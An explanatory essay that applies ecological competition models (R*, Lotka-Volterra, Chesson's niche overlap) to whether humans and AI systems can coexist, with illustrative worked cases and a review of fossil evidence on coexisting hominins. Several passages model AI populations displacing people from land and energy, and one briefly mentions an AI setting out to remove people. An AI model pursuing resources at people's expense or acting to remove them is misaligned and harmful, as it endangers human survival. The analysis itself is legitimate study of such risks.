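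Another explanation is that the algae have more limiting factors than it seems. Burson et al. (2019) report that species can coexist stably on a single limiting nutrient by using different parts of the light spectrum, in which case light counts as several resources.

Wang and Liu offer a different answer, based on what happens when two hunters chase the same prey. In one of their models, two predator species share a single prey species, and one predator's death rate is 8% higher than the other's. The two predators cannot coexist if each animal hunts alone, but both persist at steady numbers if members of the same species can join each other's chases. When a predator species becomes common, more of its members are then occupied in the same chases, which limits its own growth.

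These results are evidence that exclusion is not automatic, but they are reassuring about AI only if some of the rapid changes in technology favour people, as different seasons favour different plankton. Successive improvements in AI could all favour AI instead.

### What a cognitive niche might contain

Tilman's definition can be applied to each thing that people might mean when they speak of competing for a cognitive niche.

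| Candidate | Does more of it help a population grow? | Does one user leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Often | No |
| Knowledge | Yes | No |
| Prey and other opportunities won by reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Paid demand for cognitive work | Yes, for those who live on their wages | Yes, though spending renews it |
| Energy, land and materials | Yes | Yes |

Intelligence is not itself a limiting resource, because one person's ability to reason does not use up anyone else's. Two firms may compete for an engineer's limited working hours, but thinking requires a body that needs food or a chip that needs electricity, so the underlying shortage is of bodies, chips and the things that keep them running.

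Using knowledge does not deplete it either, as Pinker's point about sharing know-how implies. People can make knowledge scarce through secrecy or patents, and a company that lacks a rival's secret may go bankrupt. But that scarcity ends when the secret leaks or the patent expires, whereas food that has been eaten cannot be recovered. Knowledge can still make other resources run out faster. If every fishing crew learns where fish gather to spawn, the crews may soon run short of fish.

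Prey comes closer to what Tooby and DeVore had in mind. Hunters need reasoning to catch an armadillo, and once one band has eaten it, another can't. Some modern opportunities also take intelligence to exploit and are used up in the process. A trader who notices that wheat is cheaper in one city than in another can profit by buying in the first and selling in the second, but this brings the two prices closer together and leaves less profit for the next trader.

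It still does not amount to a single niche, because reasoning opens up many foods. One lineage might be short of roots and another short of shellfish, and both could persist under Levin's limit. Wolpoff would reply that each could learn to eat the other's food. Tilman's analysis partly supports him. If two foods are perfect substitutes and both species eat them in proportion to their abundance, the species can coexist only if the foods arrive in one exact ratio, so in practice one species disappears. If their diets keep differing at all, they can coexist over a range of ratios. So the argument has some force for early human relatives, provided that they learned to eat the same foods in the same way, but little force for AI systems, because they do not need food.

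Paid demand for cognitive work is the candidate resource that worries most people today. If a family hires an AI tutor, it does not need a human tutor for the same lesson, so the two compete. But Tilman's equations assume that the supply of a resource does not depend on its consumers, as when cows eat grass without producing more of it. Demand for work does not fit this assumption, because workers spend their wages on other people's work.

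The prospects of human tutors therefore depend on who has money to spend. Suppose the families of a town pay $1 million a year for tutoring, and AI tutors then do the same work for $100,000. The families have $900,000 left. If they spend it on music lessons and restaurant meals that people provide, human work in the town may not shrink. If they spend it on more AI services, most of it will go to the owners of the machines. And if the families earned their living from work that AI now does, they may no longer have the original $1 million. Even for tutors with no other income, paid demand for their work is only a way to get food and shelter.

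Energy, land and materials pass both parts of the test. Tilman notes that every organism needs a source of energy and elements such as carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus. He also suggests that space can count as an essential resource, because some prairie plants need patches of open ground. Machines need energy, space and materials too, and a field that AI systems cover with solar panels, as in Bardi's account, cannot also be a wheat field. The metal in a machine can be recycled, but not while the machine is running. But none of these needs depends on intelligence, since moss also needs light and a surface to grow on, and an aluminium smelter needs a great deal of electricity.

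### What intelligence contributes

If the contest is over energy, land and materials, intelligence helps to decide who wins but does not define the niche. It can lower a population's *R*\* through any of the three numbers in the formula. The fast grower loses because its *R*\* is 1.0 and its rival's is 0.67, but any one of three changes would make it win. If it learned to find scarce food twice as well, its *K* would fall from 4 to 2 and its *R*\* to 0.5. If it learned to avoid half of its losses, or to grow twice as fast, its *R*\* would fall to 0.44.

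Sharper teeth or deeper roots could have the same effect. Intelligence also uses resources, because a larger brain needs more food and a larger computer needs more electricity. A more intelligent population has a lower *R*\* only if its intelligence saves or gains more than it uses.

In a market, a high price plays a similar role to a low level of a resource. Whoever can stay in business, or stay alive, at the highest price outlasts the other buyers. This is how Moravec's robot industries would displace people. But what a buyer can pay depends on income and property as well as intelligence, so a very intelligent tenant may have to leave a city where a much less intelligent landlord lives comfortably.

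The claim that there is only one niche for general intelligence then becomes a claim about how many populations of any kind can live on the same scarce resources. Weeds, for example, take light, water and nitrogen that farmers want for their wheat, and farmers usually win because they can plough, hoe and spray. The farmers' intelligence largely decides the outcome, but they compete with weeds, which have no intelligence, because both need the same field.

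## How much niche difference coexistence requires

Most competitors, including people and AI systems, share only some of the resources they need. The weaker competitor can then survive if the stronger one's advantage is small enough. Ecologists use a pair of equations to calculate how small it has to be.

### The competition equations

The equations bear the names of Volterra and the American mathematician Alfred Lotka. The formula that Gause used is one version of them. In another common version, the two populations grow at these rates:

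d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − *α*₁₁*N*₁ − *α*₁₂*N*₂)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − *α*₂₂*N*₂ − *α*₂₁*N*₁)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are again the population sizes, and d*N*₁/d*t* is how fast the first is changing. *r*₁ is the rate at which each of its members would multiply if the place were empty. The bracket is the fraction of that rate left after crowding. Each member of population 1 lowers it by *α*₁₁, and each member of population 2 lowers it by *α*₁₂. (The first subscript marks the population being harmed, and the second the one causing the harm.) Population 1 stops growing when the bracket reaches zero and shrinks when the bracket is negative.

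Alone, population 1 stops growing at its full size of 1/*α*₁₁ members. For the pasture that feeds 100 cows, *α*₁₁ is 0.01. A sheep eats a fifth as much as a cow, so *α*₁₂ is 0.002.

### Growing when rare

Two populations coexist if each can recover after becoming rare. To test this, suppose that population 2 has the place to itself and has reached its full size of 1/*α*₂₂. A few members of population 1 then arrive. There are so few of them that they hardly crowd one another, so *α*₁₁*N*₁ is close to zero and each newcomer multiplies at the rate

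*r*₁(1 − *α*₁₂/*α*₂₂)

This is positive only if *α*₁₂ is smaller than *α*₂₂. Swapping the populations gives the second condition, that *α*₂₁ must be smaller than *α*₁₁. So each population must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's.

The fraction *α*₁₂/*α*₂₂ is the share of population 1's room that population 2 takes up at full size. If the share is below 100%, some room is left and the newcomers increase. On the pasture it is exactly 100%, because 500 sheep would eat all the grass that 100 cows need. If the sheep got some of their food from shrubs that cows avoid, a few sheep could live even on a pasture full of cows.

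The growth rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ do not affect the result of the test. They determine how quickly a population grows or shrinks, but not which of the two it does. AI systems' speed of copying would therefore bring the outcome sooner without changing it, unless it also changed the *α*'s. (Faster growth can lower a population's *R*\*, for example, and in these equations that would appear as a change in the *α*'s.)

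The test is exact for two populations that follow these equations. It is less reliable elsewhere, as Johnson and Hastings (2022) explain in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*. Some animals cannot increase from very low numbers because they fail to find mates, yet can live alongside a competitor once both are common. In other cases, a newcomer increases at first but the resident later drives it out.

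### Overlap and advantage

The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote the test in terms of two quantities. One is niche overlap, *ρ*, and the other is the competitive advantage of population 1 over population 2, *κ*₁/*κ*₂:

*ρ* = √(*α*₁₂*α*₂₁ / *α*₁₁*α*₂₂)

*κ*₁/*κ*₂ = √(*α*₂₁*α*₂₂ / *α*₁₁*α*₁₂)

Multiplying the two gives *α*₂₁/*α*₁₁, the share of population 2's room that population 1 takes at full size. Dividing *ρ* by *κ*₁/*κ*₂ gives *α*₁₂/*α*₂₂, the share that population 2 takes from population 1. Both shares must be less than 1, so coexistence requires

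*ρ* < *κ*₁/*κ*₂ < 1/*ρ*

Chesson called *κ*₁/*κ*₂ a fitness ratio. Johnson and Hastings prefer "competitive advantage", because biologists already use "fitness" to mean something different, a population's ability to grow when rare.

The right-hand side of the condition, 1/*ρ*, is the largest advantage that the weaker population can survive.

| Niche overlap | Largest advantage that allows coexistence |
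|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 5 times |
| 0.1 | 10 times |

If two populations' niches overlap completely, any difference in competitive ability prevents coexistence, as in Hardin's example of two bank depositors. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) points out that even perfectly matched populations need some difference in their niches, because otherwise neither can recover when it becomes rare.

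Ecologists once hoped to find a minimum difference that would apply to all species. In 1959 Hutchinson noticed that closely related animals living together often differed in the size of their feeding parts by a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins introduced the term "limiting similarity" for the point at which species are too alike to coexist. Robert May later suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the centres of two species' diets should be at least as far apart as the spread of each diet.

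Under Chesson's condition, the niche difference a species needs depends on how strong its competitor is, so no single minimum applies to every pair. Suppose two bird species eat the same total amount, and each one's diet forms a bell curve around its favourite seed size, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The overlap is then e^(−*d*²/16), where *d* is the distance in millimetres between their favourite sizes. If the favourites are 2 mm apart, as May's rule requires, the overlap is 0.78 and the weaker species can survive a disadvantage of up to 1.3 times. The largest disadvantage it can survive rises to 2.7 times at 4 mm and 9.5 times at 6 mm.

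Someone arguing for a single niche therefore doesn't have to show that humans and AI have the same niche, since an overlap of 0.2 is already fatal to humans if AI's advantage is more than fivefold. To argue that different niches would allow coexistence, it isn't enough to point out that people eat and machines don't, because this shows that the overlap is below 1 but not that it is small enough.

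*Niche differences not fitness differences explain predicted coexistence* (2022) combined measurements of many pairs of species and concluded that niche differences mattered more for predicted coexistence than how evenly matched the competitors were. That is mildly encouraging for people, whose needs are very unlike a machine's. But the plants and microbes in such studies could not redesign themselves every few months, as AI might, so AI's advantage could be far outside the range that ecologists have measured.

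### A worked case for humans and AI

Nobody has measured these coefficients for humans and AI, so the numbers are illustrative. Let AI systems be population 1 and humans population 2, and measure each as a fraction of its full size, so that *α*₁₁ and *α*₂₂ are both 1. Suppose AI at full size would take 80% of the land, energy and materials that people need (*α*₂₁ = 0.8), while people at full size would take 5% of what AI needs (*α*₁₂ = 0.05).

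The overlap is √(0.05 × 0.8) = 0.2, and AI's advantage is √(0.8/0.05) = 4. Since 4 is less than 5, both populations persist. Setting both growth rates to zero gives their final sizes:

AI = (1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.99

Humans = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.21

AI reaches 99% of the size it would have had alone, and humans reach 21%. If the Earth could otherwise support 8 billion people, about 1.7 billion would remain. In the equations, this is stable coexistence, because the human population would recover if it fell a little further.

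With the overlap fixed at 0.2, the human share falls steadily as AI's advantage grows.

| AI's advantage | Share of people's room that AI takes at full size | Humans, as a share of their full size | AI, as a share of its full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 40% | 63% | 94% |
| 4 | 80% | 21% | 99% |
| 4.9 | 98% | 2% | Almost 100% |
| 5 or more | 100% or more | 0 | 100% |

Most of the fall in human population comes before the threshold at which coexistence fails. Humans and AI can coexist at an advantage of either 1 or 4.9, but about 6.7 billion people would remain at 1 and fewer than 200 million at 4.9.

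The advantage may also change with time. Suppose the overlap stays at 0.1, AI and people start out evenly matched, and AI's advantage doubles every year. At first, AI at full size would take 10% of people's room. That share would rise to 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three, and would reach 100% after about 3.3 years (log₂ 10), when the advantage reaches 10. Halving the overlap to 0.05 would delay this by only one year, the time the advantage takes to double once more. Differences in niche therefore protect people for long only if AI's advantage levels off, or if the overlap keeps shrinking as fast as the advantage grows.

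People would not die out immediately if the threshold were crossed. Suppose the advantage stopped at 20, so that AI at full size took twice the room people need, and that human numbers can grow by at most 2% a year. Once people had become rare, their numbers would fall by about 2% a year, halving every 35 years. There could be time to change course, if people still had the power to do so.

The advantage is also hard to change without changing the overlap, because both are calculated from the same four coefficients. If AI in the first example spread onto more farmland and *α*₂₁ rose from 0.8 to 1.25, the advantage would rise from 4 to 5. But the overlap would also rise, from 0.2 to 0.25, and people could then survive an advantage of only 4. Some ecologists think this makes the two quantities misleading. Johnson and Hastings disagree, arguing that scientists often find it useful to distinguish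 things that depend on each other, such as ecology and evolution.

Whatever the overlap and advantage are, people can recover from low numbers only if AI limits their growth less than it limits its own (*α*₂₁ < *α*₁₁). So something must stop AI from growing before it takes everything people need. A shortage of chips could do this, since people can live without chips, but a shortage of farmland could not, because AI would stop growing only when the farmland was gone.

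### Arriving first

Overlap in Chesson's formula is greater than 1 when, on average, each population holds back the other more than it holds back itself. Competitors can do this by poisoning each other, for example, or by using up what the other needs most. If *ρ* is 1.5 and the two are evenly matched, each at full size takes up 150% of the other's room. Neither can then grow from low numbers where the other is established, so whichever arrives first keeps its rival out. This priority effect requires the advantage to lie between 1/*ρ* and *ρ*.

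Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, tested for this with four strains of yeast that live in flower nectar. They introduced a few cells of one strain into an established population of another, then did the reverse, in artificial nectars that varied in sugar and acidity. Of the 32 combinations they could analyse, 13 showed priority effects, 19 showed one strain excluding the other whichever came first, and none showed coexistence, but fewer than half of these results were statistically clear.

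The yeast strains had a fixed competitive ranking. A weaker strain could never invade an established stronger one, but once established, it could sometimes keep a stronger one out. This happened more often in sugary nectar, where the strains were more evenly matched. Adding amino acids, a scarce food for the yeasts, seldom let the excluded strain in, so the residents had not kept it out simply by eating them. Grainger and colleagues suggest that toxins or subtler changes in the nectar may have kept it out.

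Bostrom remarks that humans filled their niche by getting there first. One problem with relying on this priority effect to keep AI out is that it works only against a competitor with a modest advantage. With an overlap of 1.5, people could keep AI out only while its advantage was below 1.5. If the advantage started at 1 and doubled every year, they could do so for about seven months.

Another problem with relying on a priority effect is that the resident has no fallback. Priority effects occur when the overlap is above 1, where no level of advantage allows both populations to persist. If the defence fails, the resident will eventually be displaced.

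Finally, humans do not seem to be keeping AI out through a priority effect, in which a newcomer's numbers shrink wherever the resident is well established. There are more than 8 billion people, yet the number of AI systems has grown quickly. It has grown because people build and run them, and the equations do not include that kind of help. People could still decide to stop, but that would be a decision about law and investment, and it would not depend on their having arrived first.

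Being first may have more modest benefits. Zou and Rudolf's *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects* distinguishes the kind of priority effect described above from a kind in which competitors change with time. For example, a tadpole that hatches early is bigger than its rivals when they hatch. Human institutions have a similar head start, since people have had centuries to develop laws and property rights. But this head start shrinks if the latecomer develops faster.

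A species that arrives early can also secure a share of the habitat without excluding its competitor. *Order of arrival promotes coexistence via spatial niche preemption* describes an experiment with two species of spider mite on tomato plants. From their measurements, the researchers predicted that the two species would coexist if the weaker one arrived first and occupied part of the plant. They had expected priority effects but did not find them. The equivalent for people would be to secure particular land or resources before AI needed them, which would work only if people could keep them.

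### Chance and extinction

In the equations, populations change smoothly and can include fractions of an individual. A real population can lose its last individual to a run of bad luck, even where the equations predict coexistence. Badali and Zilman (2019) calculated how long such an extinction takes for two evenly matched species with random births and deaths, in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion*.

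If two species have identical niches, nothing restores their relative numbers after a chance change, so the numbers drift until one species dies out. This takes roughly 0.69*K* generations on average, where *K* is the number of individuals that the place can support. If the niches don't overlap at all, it takes roughly e^*K*/(2*K*) generations. With room for 100 individuals, the average is about 69 generations for identical niches and more than 10⁴¹ for niches that don't overlap.

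For any overlap *ρ* below 1, Badali and Zilman found that the time until one species dies out grows exponentially with *K*, with an exponent of roughly *K*(1 − *ρ*)/[2(1 + *ρ*)]. At an overlap of 0.9, raising *K* by about 26 individuals doubles this time. At 0.99, doubling it requires about 276 more. They conclude that two species will in effect coexist unless their niches are exactly the same. The exponential growth matters less in very small populations, though, and it can be much weaker when the species are unequal.

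This result is less reassuring for people than it sounds. Bad luck is not the main danger to a population of billions, since the formula gives 8 billion individuals more than 5 billion generations even with identical niches. The calculation also assumes that the pair can already coexist, so it doesn't apply once AI's advantage exceeds 1/*ρ*. It would matter more for a small remnant, such as the 2% in the table above, if its members lived in scattered groups of a few dozen.

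Badali and Zilman also calculated that a single newcomer has a chance of about 1 − *ρ* of establishing itself among a large resident population, which is 10% at an overlap of 0.9. Ten separate attempts would then have about a 65% chance of at least one success. If newcomers keep arriving, the residents are therefore unlikely to keep all of them out.

Field data suggest that small populations can coexist for a long time. *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world?* (Schreiber, Levine and colleagues, 2023) used measurements from 90 pairings of 18 annual plants in California to predict how long both species in a pair would last. For pairs that should coexist according to the equations, the predicted time was more than 1,000 years, even in a community of 10 individuals. The species' ability to grow when rare explained 60% of the variation in these times, and this ability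 and their usual population sizes together explained more than 99%.

These predictions come from a model in which the only randomness is in how many seeds each plant leaves. Johnson and Hastings doubt that anyone can estimate extinction times accurately, because rare catastrophes may cause many extinctions. They cite an analysis in which only 3–5% of animal populations had suffered a catastrophe, but longer records were more likely to contain one.

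### What the equations leave out

The *α*'s in these equations are constants, but people and AI systems can both learn to live on new resources. Even in biology, competition can change the competitors. Wittmann and Fukami (2018) modelled two species that interfere with each other, where resisting the interference brings some other disadvantage. As a species became common, it evolved less resistance, and the rare species could then win back some places. A dominant AI population might similarly drop burdensome defences against people, but it might also develop better ones.

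Fast change in one direction causes a more basic problem, because testing whether a population can grow when rare requires its long-run average growth rate, which does not exist if conditions never settle. Johnson and Hastings accept the test when the environment changes much more slowly than the populations do. For example, algae can invade a lake within a couple of years, while the climate takes decades to change noticeably. With humans and AI, the environment changes faster than the human population, since a human generation lasts more than 20 years and developers release new AI models every few months. The figure of 3.3 years therefore marks when conditions would stop allowing coexistence, and is not a forecast of human numbers.

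Human populations also do not always grow until resources run out. In many rich countries, people have fewer than two children on average, although food is plentiful. Competition with AI might make people poorer or less influential long before it affected population size.

Chesson's condition covers only two populations, and no equally simple rule exists for three or more. Many lineages of AI may compete, and they might hold one another back or jointly take more from people. In *Environmental engineering is an emergent feature of diverse ecosystems*, Advani, Bunin and Mehta (2017) simulated communities of 30 species and 30 resources. A smaller fraction of species survived when each species could use more of the resources. This fits the argument that generality removes refuges.

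The equations also assume that competition always does harm, so they cannot describe populations that help each other, such as those modelled in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026). They also leave out strategy, although people and AI systems might threaten each other, wait or make agreements. *Serious Games* (2025) suggests modelling a dispute between them as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer greater losses the longer it lasts and the side that holds out longer gets the resource. The winner then depends on how much each side values the resource and how much loss it can bear. Repeated disputes might lead to conventions for sharing.

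Finally, in this model one population can harm another only by crowding it. Britain lost its wolves mainly because people hunted and trapped them, not because people ate all the deer. An ecologist who estimated the *α*'s from deer alone could have concluded that the wolves would survive. Likewise, an estimate based on land and electricity would miss both an AI system that set out to remove people and one that set land aside for them.

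## What the record of human relatives shows

Nobody has measured how strongly humans and AI would compete, but intelligent lineages did live side by side in the human family's past. Under Wolpoff's single-species hypothesis, every human relative had culture, and culture gave them all the same niche. If so, no two of them should have lived in the same place for long, a prediction that fossils could test.

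### The skulls and footprints of Koobi Fora

By the mid-1970s, researchers had reported fossils of two kinds of human relatives from the same period in eastern Africa. In *Australopithecus, Homo erectus and the single species hypothesis*, Leakey and Walker (1976) found some of this evidence compelling, but thought that some of it suffered from broken bones, uncertain geology or ambiguous anatomy. They then presented a much better specimen, a *Homo erectus* skull (KNM-ER 3733) from Koobi Fora, on the eastern side of Lake Turkana in Kenya. Researchers had already found the skull of a robust australopithecine (KNM-ER 406) in the same deposits. Most researchers now call this heavy-jawed relative *Paranthropus boisei*.

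Both skulls are roughly 1.7 million years old. KNM-ER 3733 had a brain of about 850 cubic centimetres, nearly two-thirds the size of a modern one. KNM-ER 406 had a brain of only about 510, a very broad face, and a bony crest on top where large chewing muscles attached. Supporters of a single species had attributed some earlier differences between fossils to sex. Male gorillas do have larger crests than females, but they also have larger brains, while the crested skull from Koobi Fora had a brain 40% smaller than the other skull's.

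The two skulls refuted the strong form of the hypothesis, that only one human relative of any kind could exist at a time. Mayr had retreated from that position long before. Tattersall (2023), in *Let Sleeping Syntheses Lie*, recounts that when the South African palaeontologist John Robinson objected in 1953 that the robust and lightly built australopithecines were separate lineages, Mayr quickly but grudgingly agreed.

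Skulls from the same deposits still do not prove that two species met. Such deposits can take thousands or tens of thousands of years to build up, so one species might have arrived after the other had left. Footprints narrow the gap to days. In 2021 researchers at Koobi Fora discovered a surface of lakeside mud, slightly more than 1.5 million years old, that fresh sediment had covered soon after animals walked on it. Hatala, Roach and colleagues (2024), in *Footprint evidence for locomotor diversity and shared habitats among early Pleistocene hominins*, describe a line of prints from one individual and three separate prints that probably came from three others. ("Hominins" are humans and their relatives since the split from chimpanzees.)

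When people walk on soft ground, deeper footprints are more arched because of the way the foot rolls from heel to toe. In a comparison with 340 modern human footprints, two of the separate prints fitted this pattern, but the line of prints was much too flat for its depth. The angle of the walker's big toe also varied more from step to step, by 16 degrees on one foot and 19 on the other, while in modern people it seldom varies by more than 11.

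Hatala and colleagues attribute the flat prints to *P. boisei* and the arched ones to *H. erectus*, partly because these are the only two relatives researchers have confidently identified at Koobi Fora from that time. They acknowledge that a single species with unusually varied feet could have made both. However, the same two kinds of print appear together at a site about 40 kilometres away, and the sites in the area span about 200,000 years. The two species therefore seem to have shared the lakeshore repeatedly.

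Species can share a shore without eating the same food, and antelope and giant storks walked on the same mud. Hatala and colleagues suggest that *H. erectus* and *P. boisei* competed little, because their teeth and bodies suited different diets. Later changes in climate might have made food scarcer and competition stronger, which could have pushed *Homo* towards riskier but more rewarding foods.

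### Whether both species had culture

A defender of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that *Paranthropus* relied little on culture. It may have got its food mainly with its jaws and teeth, in which case the two skulls do not show that two species with culture lived together. In *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, van Holstein and Foley (2024) point out that neither *Australopithecus* nor *Paranthropus* depended on stone tools as much as *Homo* did.

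But the reply undermines Wolpoff's own inference of tool use from upright walking. *P. boisei* walked upright, so if it managed without much culture, upright walking is poor evidence of culture in other hominins. *Paranthropus* may also have had tools. At Nyayanga in Kenya, archaeologists found *Paranthropus* teeth at a site with stone tools and butchered hippopotamus bones, at least 2.6 million years old, though nobody knows who made the tools.

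A better test would involve two species of *Homo*. Louis Leakey and his colleagues named *Homo habilis*, or "handy man", in 1964 because they thought it had made the stone tools found near its bones in Tanzania. *H. erectus* made more elaborate ones. In *Implications of new early Homo fossils from Ileret, east of Lake Turkana*, Spoor and colleagues (2007) concluded that the two species lived in the same lake basin for almost half a million years. Their main evidence was an upper jaw with six teeth, which they identified as *H. habilis* and dated to 1.44 million years ago from the surrounding rock layers.

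The jaw lay on the surface, which makes its date less secure. According to the press release *Exciting New Kenyan Fossils Challenge Established Views on Early Evolution* (2007), it could have come from a higher layer that has since eroded away. Higher layers are younger, so this would make the overlap longer. The larger doubt is whether the jaw belongs to *H. habilis* at all. Hatala and colleagues date the last confidently identified *H. habilis* at Koobi Fora to 1.75 million years ago, so they don't count the jaw, which is younger, as a confident identification.

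The estimated length of the overlap between *H. erectus* and *H. habilis* depends greatly on the method. In the published dates that Van Holstein and Foley collected, *H. erectus* appears 1.81 million years ago and *H. habilis* disappears 1.65 million years ago, an overlap of 160,000 years. They also estimated how long each species lived before its first known fossil and after its last. Their two models give overlaps of about 0.9 and 1.3 million years.

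Even 160,000 years would have been long enough for one species to exclude the other if they had been complete competitors. In Hardin's bank, the depositor with the slightly higher rate needed only about 47,000 years to take almost everything. Meave Leakey, one of the jaw's discoverers, inferred that each species had its own niche. That inference is circular, since it assumes that competitors without separate niches could not have coexisted, but anatomy provides some independent evidence. *H. habilis* had larger teeth and jaws, which suggests a tougher diet with more plants, while *H. erectus* may have eaten more meat and fat. The press release compares them with gorillas and chimpanzees, which live in some of the same forests and both like ripe fruit, although gorillas eat more tough vegetation.

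A third species of *Homo* may even have lived around the lake. Scientific American's *Kenyan Fossils Rekindle Debate over Early Human Diversity* reports the discovery of a face and lower jaws that resemble a puzzling skull known as 1470. Meave Leakey's team took them as evidence of another lineage, but other researchers disputed this.

### Older cases and recent finds

Several human relatives also lived at the same time before *Homo* appeared. In 2001 Meave Leakey and colleagues described a 3.5-million-year-old skull from west of Lake Turkana. *New hominin genus from eastern Africa shows diverse middle Pliocene lineages* argues that the skull differs so much from *Australopithecus afarensis*, the best-known relative of that time, that it belongs in a separate genus. The paper attributes the variety to an early spread into different diets. An ecologist would expect this if walking upright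 had opened several niches.

The most recent important find is a set of thirteen teeth from Ledi-Geraru, in the Afar region of Ethiopia, which Villmoare, Delezene and colleagues (2025) reported in *New discoveries of Australopithecus and Homo from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia*. Boston University's *Joshua Robinson co-author on a Nature article* (2025) dates the *Homo* teeth to 2.78 and 2.59 million years ago and the *Australopithecus* teeth to 2.63 million years ago. The *Australopithecus* date falls between the two *Homo* dates, which suggests that both lived in the region before 2.5 million years ago.

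The evidence is thin, however. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks notes in *New hominin teeth from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia* that the teeth represent at least four individuals who lived at different times over some 200,000 years. None of the teeth belongs to a named species. They show that two lineages lived in the same region, but not that they lived there at the same time.

| Lineages | Date | How closely the evidence places them together | Who used tools |
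|---|---|---|---|
| *A. afarensis* and the skull from west of Lake Turkana | About 3.5 million years ago | Same part of Africa | Unknown |
| *Australopithecus* and early *Homo* | 2.8–2.6 million years ago | Same area, over about 200,000 years | Uncertain |
| *P. boisei* and *H. erectus* | About 1.5 million years ago | Same mud, within hours or days | *H. erectus*, and perhaps both |
| *H. habilis* and *H. erectus* | About 1.9–1.4 million years ago | Same lake basin | Probably both |
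| Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* | Until about 40,000 years ago | They interbred | Both |

It is seldom clear which species made a stone tool, so the last column is the least certain. *Homo naledi and Pleistocene hominin evolution in subequatorial Africa* warns against guessing the maker. *H. naledi* had a brain about a third the size of ours and lived in southern Africa roughly 300,000 years ago, much later than expected for such a species. Many of its bones look like those of other species, so archaeologists cannot assume that the most intelligent relative in a region made all the tools there.

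### Hunt's attempt to revive the hypothesis

These comparisons depend on how researchers divide fossils into species. Tattersall thinks researchers still recognise too few species and use *H. erectus* as a catch-all for skulls that have little in common. Hunt (2003) argued in *The Single Species Hypothesis* that they recognise too many, when the anthropologist Frank Livingstone was calling himself the hypothesis's last living supporter.

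People who expect many species of human relatives often point to monkeys. Blue monkeys and redtail monkeys are different species with almost identical skeletons, so fossils that look alike might come from more than one species. Hunt replied that baboons and vervets have spread widely, partly on the ground, without splitting into separate species. He thought great apes were a better guide because they are closer to humans in ancestry and body size. No genus of great ape has two species living in the same place. West African chimpanzees separated from other chimpanzees about 1.6 million years ago, by his figure, but still belong to the same species.

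According to Hunt, no two human relatives alive at the same time had been separated for much longer than that. He suggested they might all have been able to interbreed. Groups could have split for a while, become different and then mixed again, in which case the human line might have been one very varied species throughout.

In 2010 geneticists reported that *H. sapiens* had interbred with Neanderthals, which supports part of this. No comparable evidence exists for *H. erectus* and *P. boisei*, whose skulls differ far more than those of any two groups of chimpanzees. If *Homo* was already a separate lineage 2.78 million years ago, the two had been separate for at least 1.2 million years when they crossed the lakeshore. That is within Hunt's limit for interbreeding, but populations that can interbreed do not always do so, and these two remained distinct.

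Even if Hunt is right, his argument does not support the single-niche view of AI. He defends the hypothesis by saying that human relatives were never fully separate species, and Hardin's principle does not apply to populations that interbreed. His argument does not address lineages that cannot merge, such as humans and machines.

*Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* analyses how long groups of mammals last and how quickly they spread. Unlike most of these groups, human relatives seem more likely to die out the longer they have existed, and their spread appears to accelerate. The paper suggests that unusual competition could explain this and might help to explain why only one species remains. But this unusual pattern weakens when the researchers recognise fewer species, so it may come partly from dividing the fossils into too many species.

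### Whether niches filled up

Van Holstein and Foley looked for signs of competition across the whole family. If species compete for a limited number of niches, new species should appear less often as the niches fill, and existing ones should die out more often. The University of Cambridge gives the example of Darwin's finches. Some evolved large beaks for eating nuts and others evolved small beaks for eating insects, and new species stopped appearing once there was a finch for each kind of food.

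They compiled about 385 fossil occurrences, estimated when each species began and ended, and compared the rates of new species and extinctions with the number of species of human relatives alive at the time. The percentages below are the probabilities of each direction of change under their three main models.

| | New species, as the number of relatives rose | Extinctions, as the number of relatives rose |
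|---|---|---|
| All human relatives | Rarer (73–82%) | No clear pattern |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | Rarer (58–67%) | No clear pattern |
| *Homo* | More common (68–84%) | Rarer (77–100%) |

The family as a whole behaved somewhat like the finches, but in *Homo*, new species formed faster when there were already more species. Van Holstein and Foley know of only a few other groups with this pattern, such as beetles on islands. They suggest that technology is part of the reason. Fire, stone tools and intensive hunting could have let *Homo* spread into new habitats, where some groups became new species. One species may also have changed its surroundings in ways that opened niches for others. Van Holstein and Foley point out that this is almost the opposite of Wolpoff's view, since in their account technology increased the number of niches instead of merging them into one.

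The result is only suggestive, because the estimated dates cover just seven species of *Homo* and all the 95% intervals for new species include zero. The stronger finding, on extinctions, has at least two explanations. Climate may have killed off several species of *Homo* at around the same time, which could produce the pattern by coincidence. Or one innovative species may have replaced several others at once, as *H. erectus* perhaps did with earlier *Homo*, and *H. sapiens* with its last relatives. Under the second explanation, niches could multiply for a long time before a single species that could use them all took them over.

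### Why one species remains

The survival of only *H. sapiens* is striking evidence for the single-niche view. About 50,000 years ago, *H. sapiens* shared the planet with Neanderthals in western Eurasia, Denisovans in Asia, and small-bodied relatives on islands in Southeast Asia. Within perhaps 20,000 years, all the others were gone. Having only one species left was unusual. By the published dates in van Holstein and Foley's table, at least two human relatives were alive for about 2 million of the last 2.35 million years.

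Competition is the obvious explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction, because *H. sapiens* was spreading through Eurasia at the time. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, which compared the climates the two groups lived in, concluded that Neanderthals retreated south while the climate elsewhere still suited them, and attributed the retreat to competition from *H. sapiens*. Isotopes in the bones of both groups also suggest that they ate a lot of meat from large plant-eaters. But *H. sapiens* did not always have the advantage. It lived in caves in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lived in the same region about 60,000 years ago.

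Cold alone does not explain why Neanderthals disappeared when they did, because they had survived earlier cold periods, but climate could have weakened them or driven them out of particular regions. Van Holstein and Foley add that *Homo* species died out at different times, both before and after major cooling, which makes it hard to attribute their extinctions to a single event.

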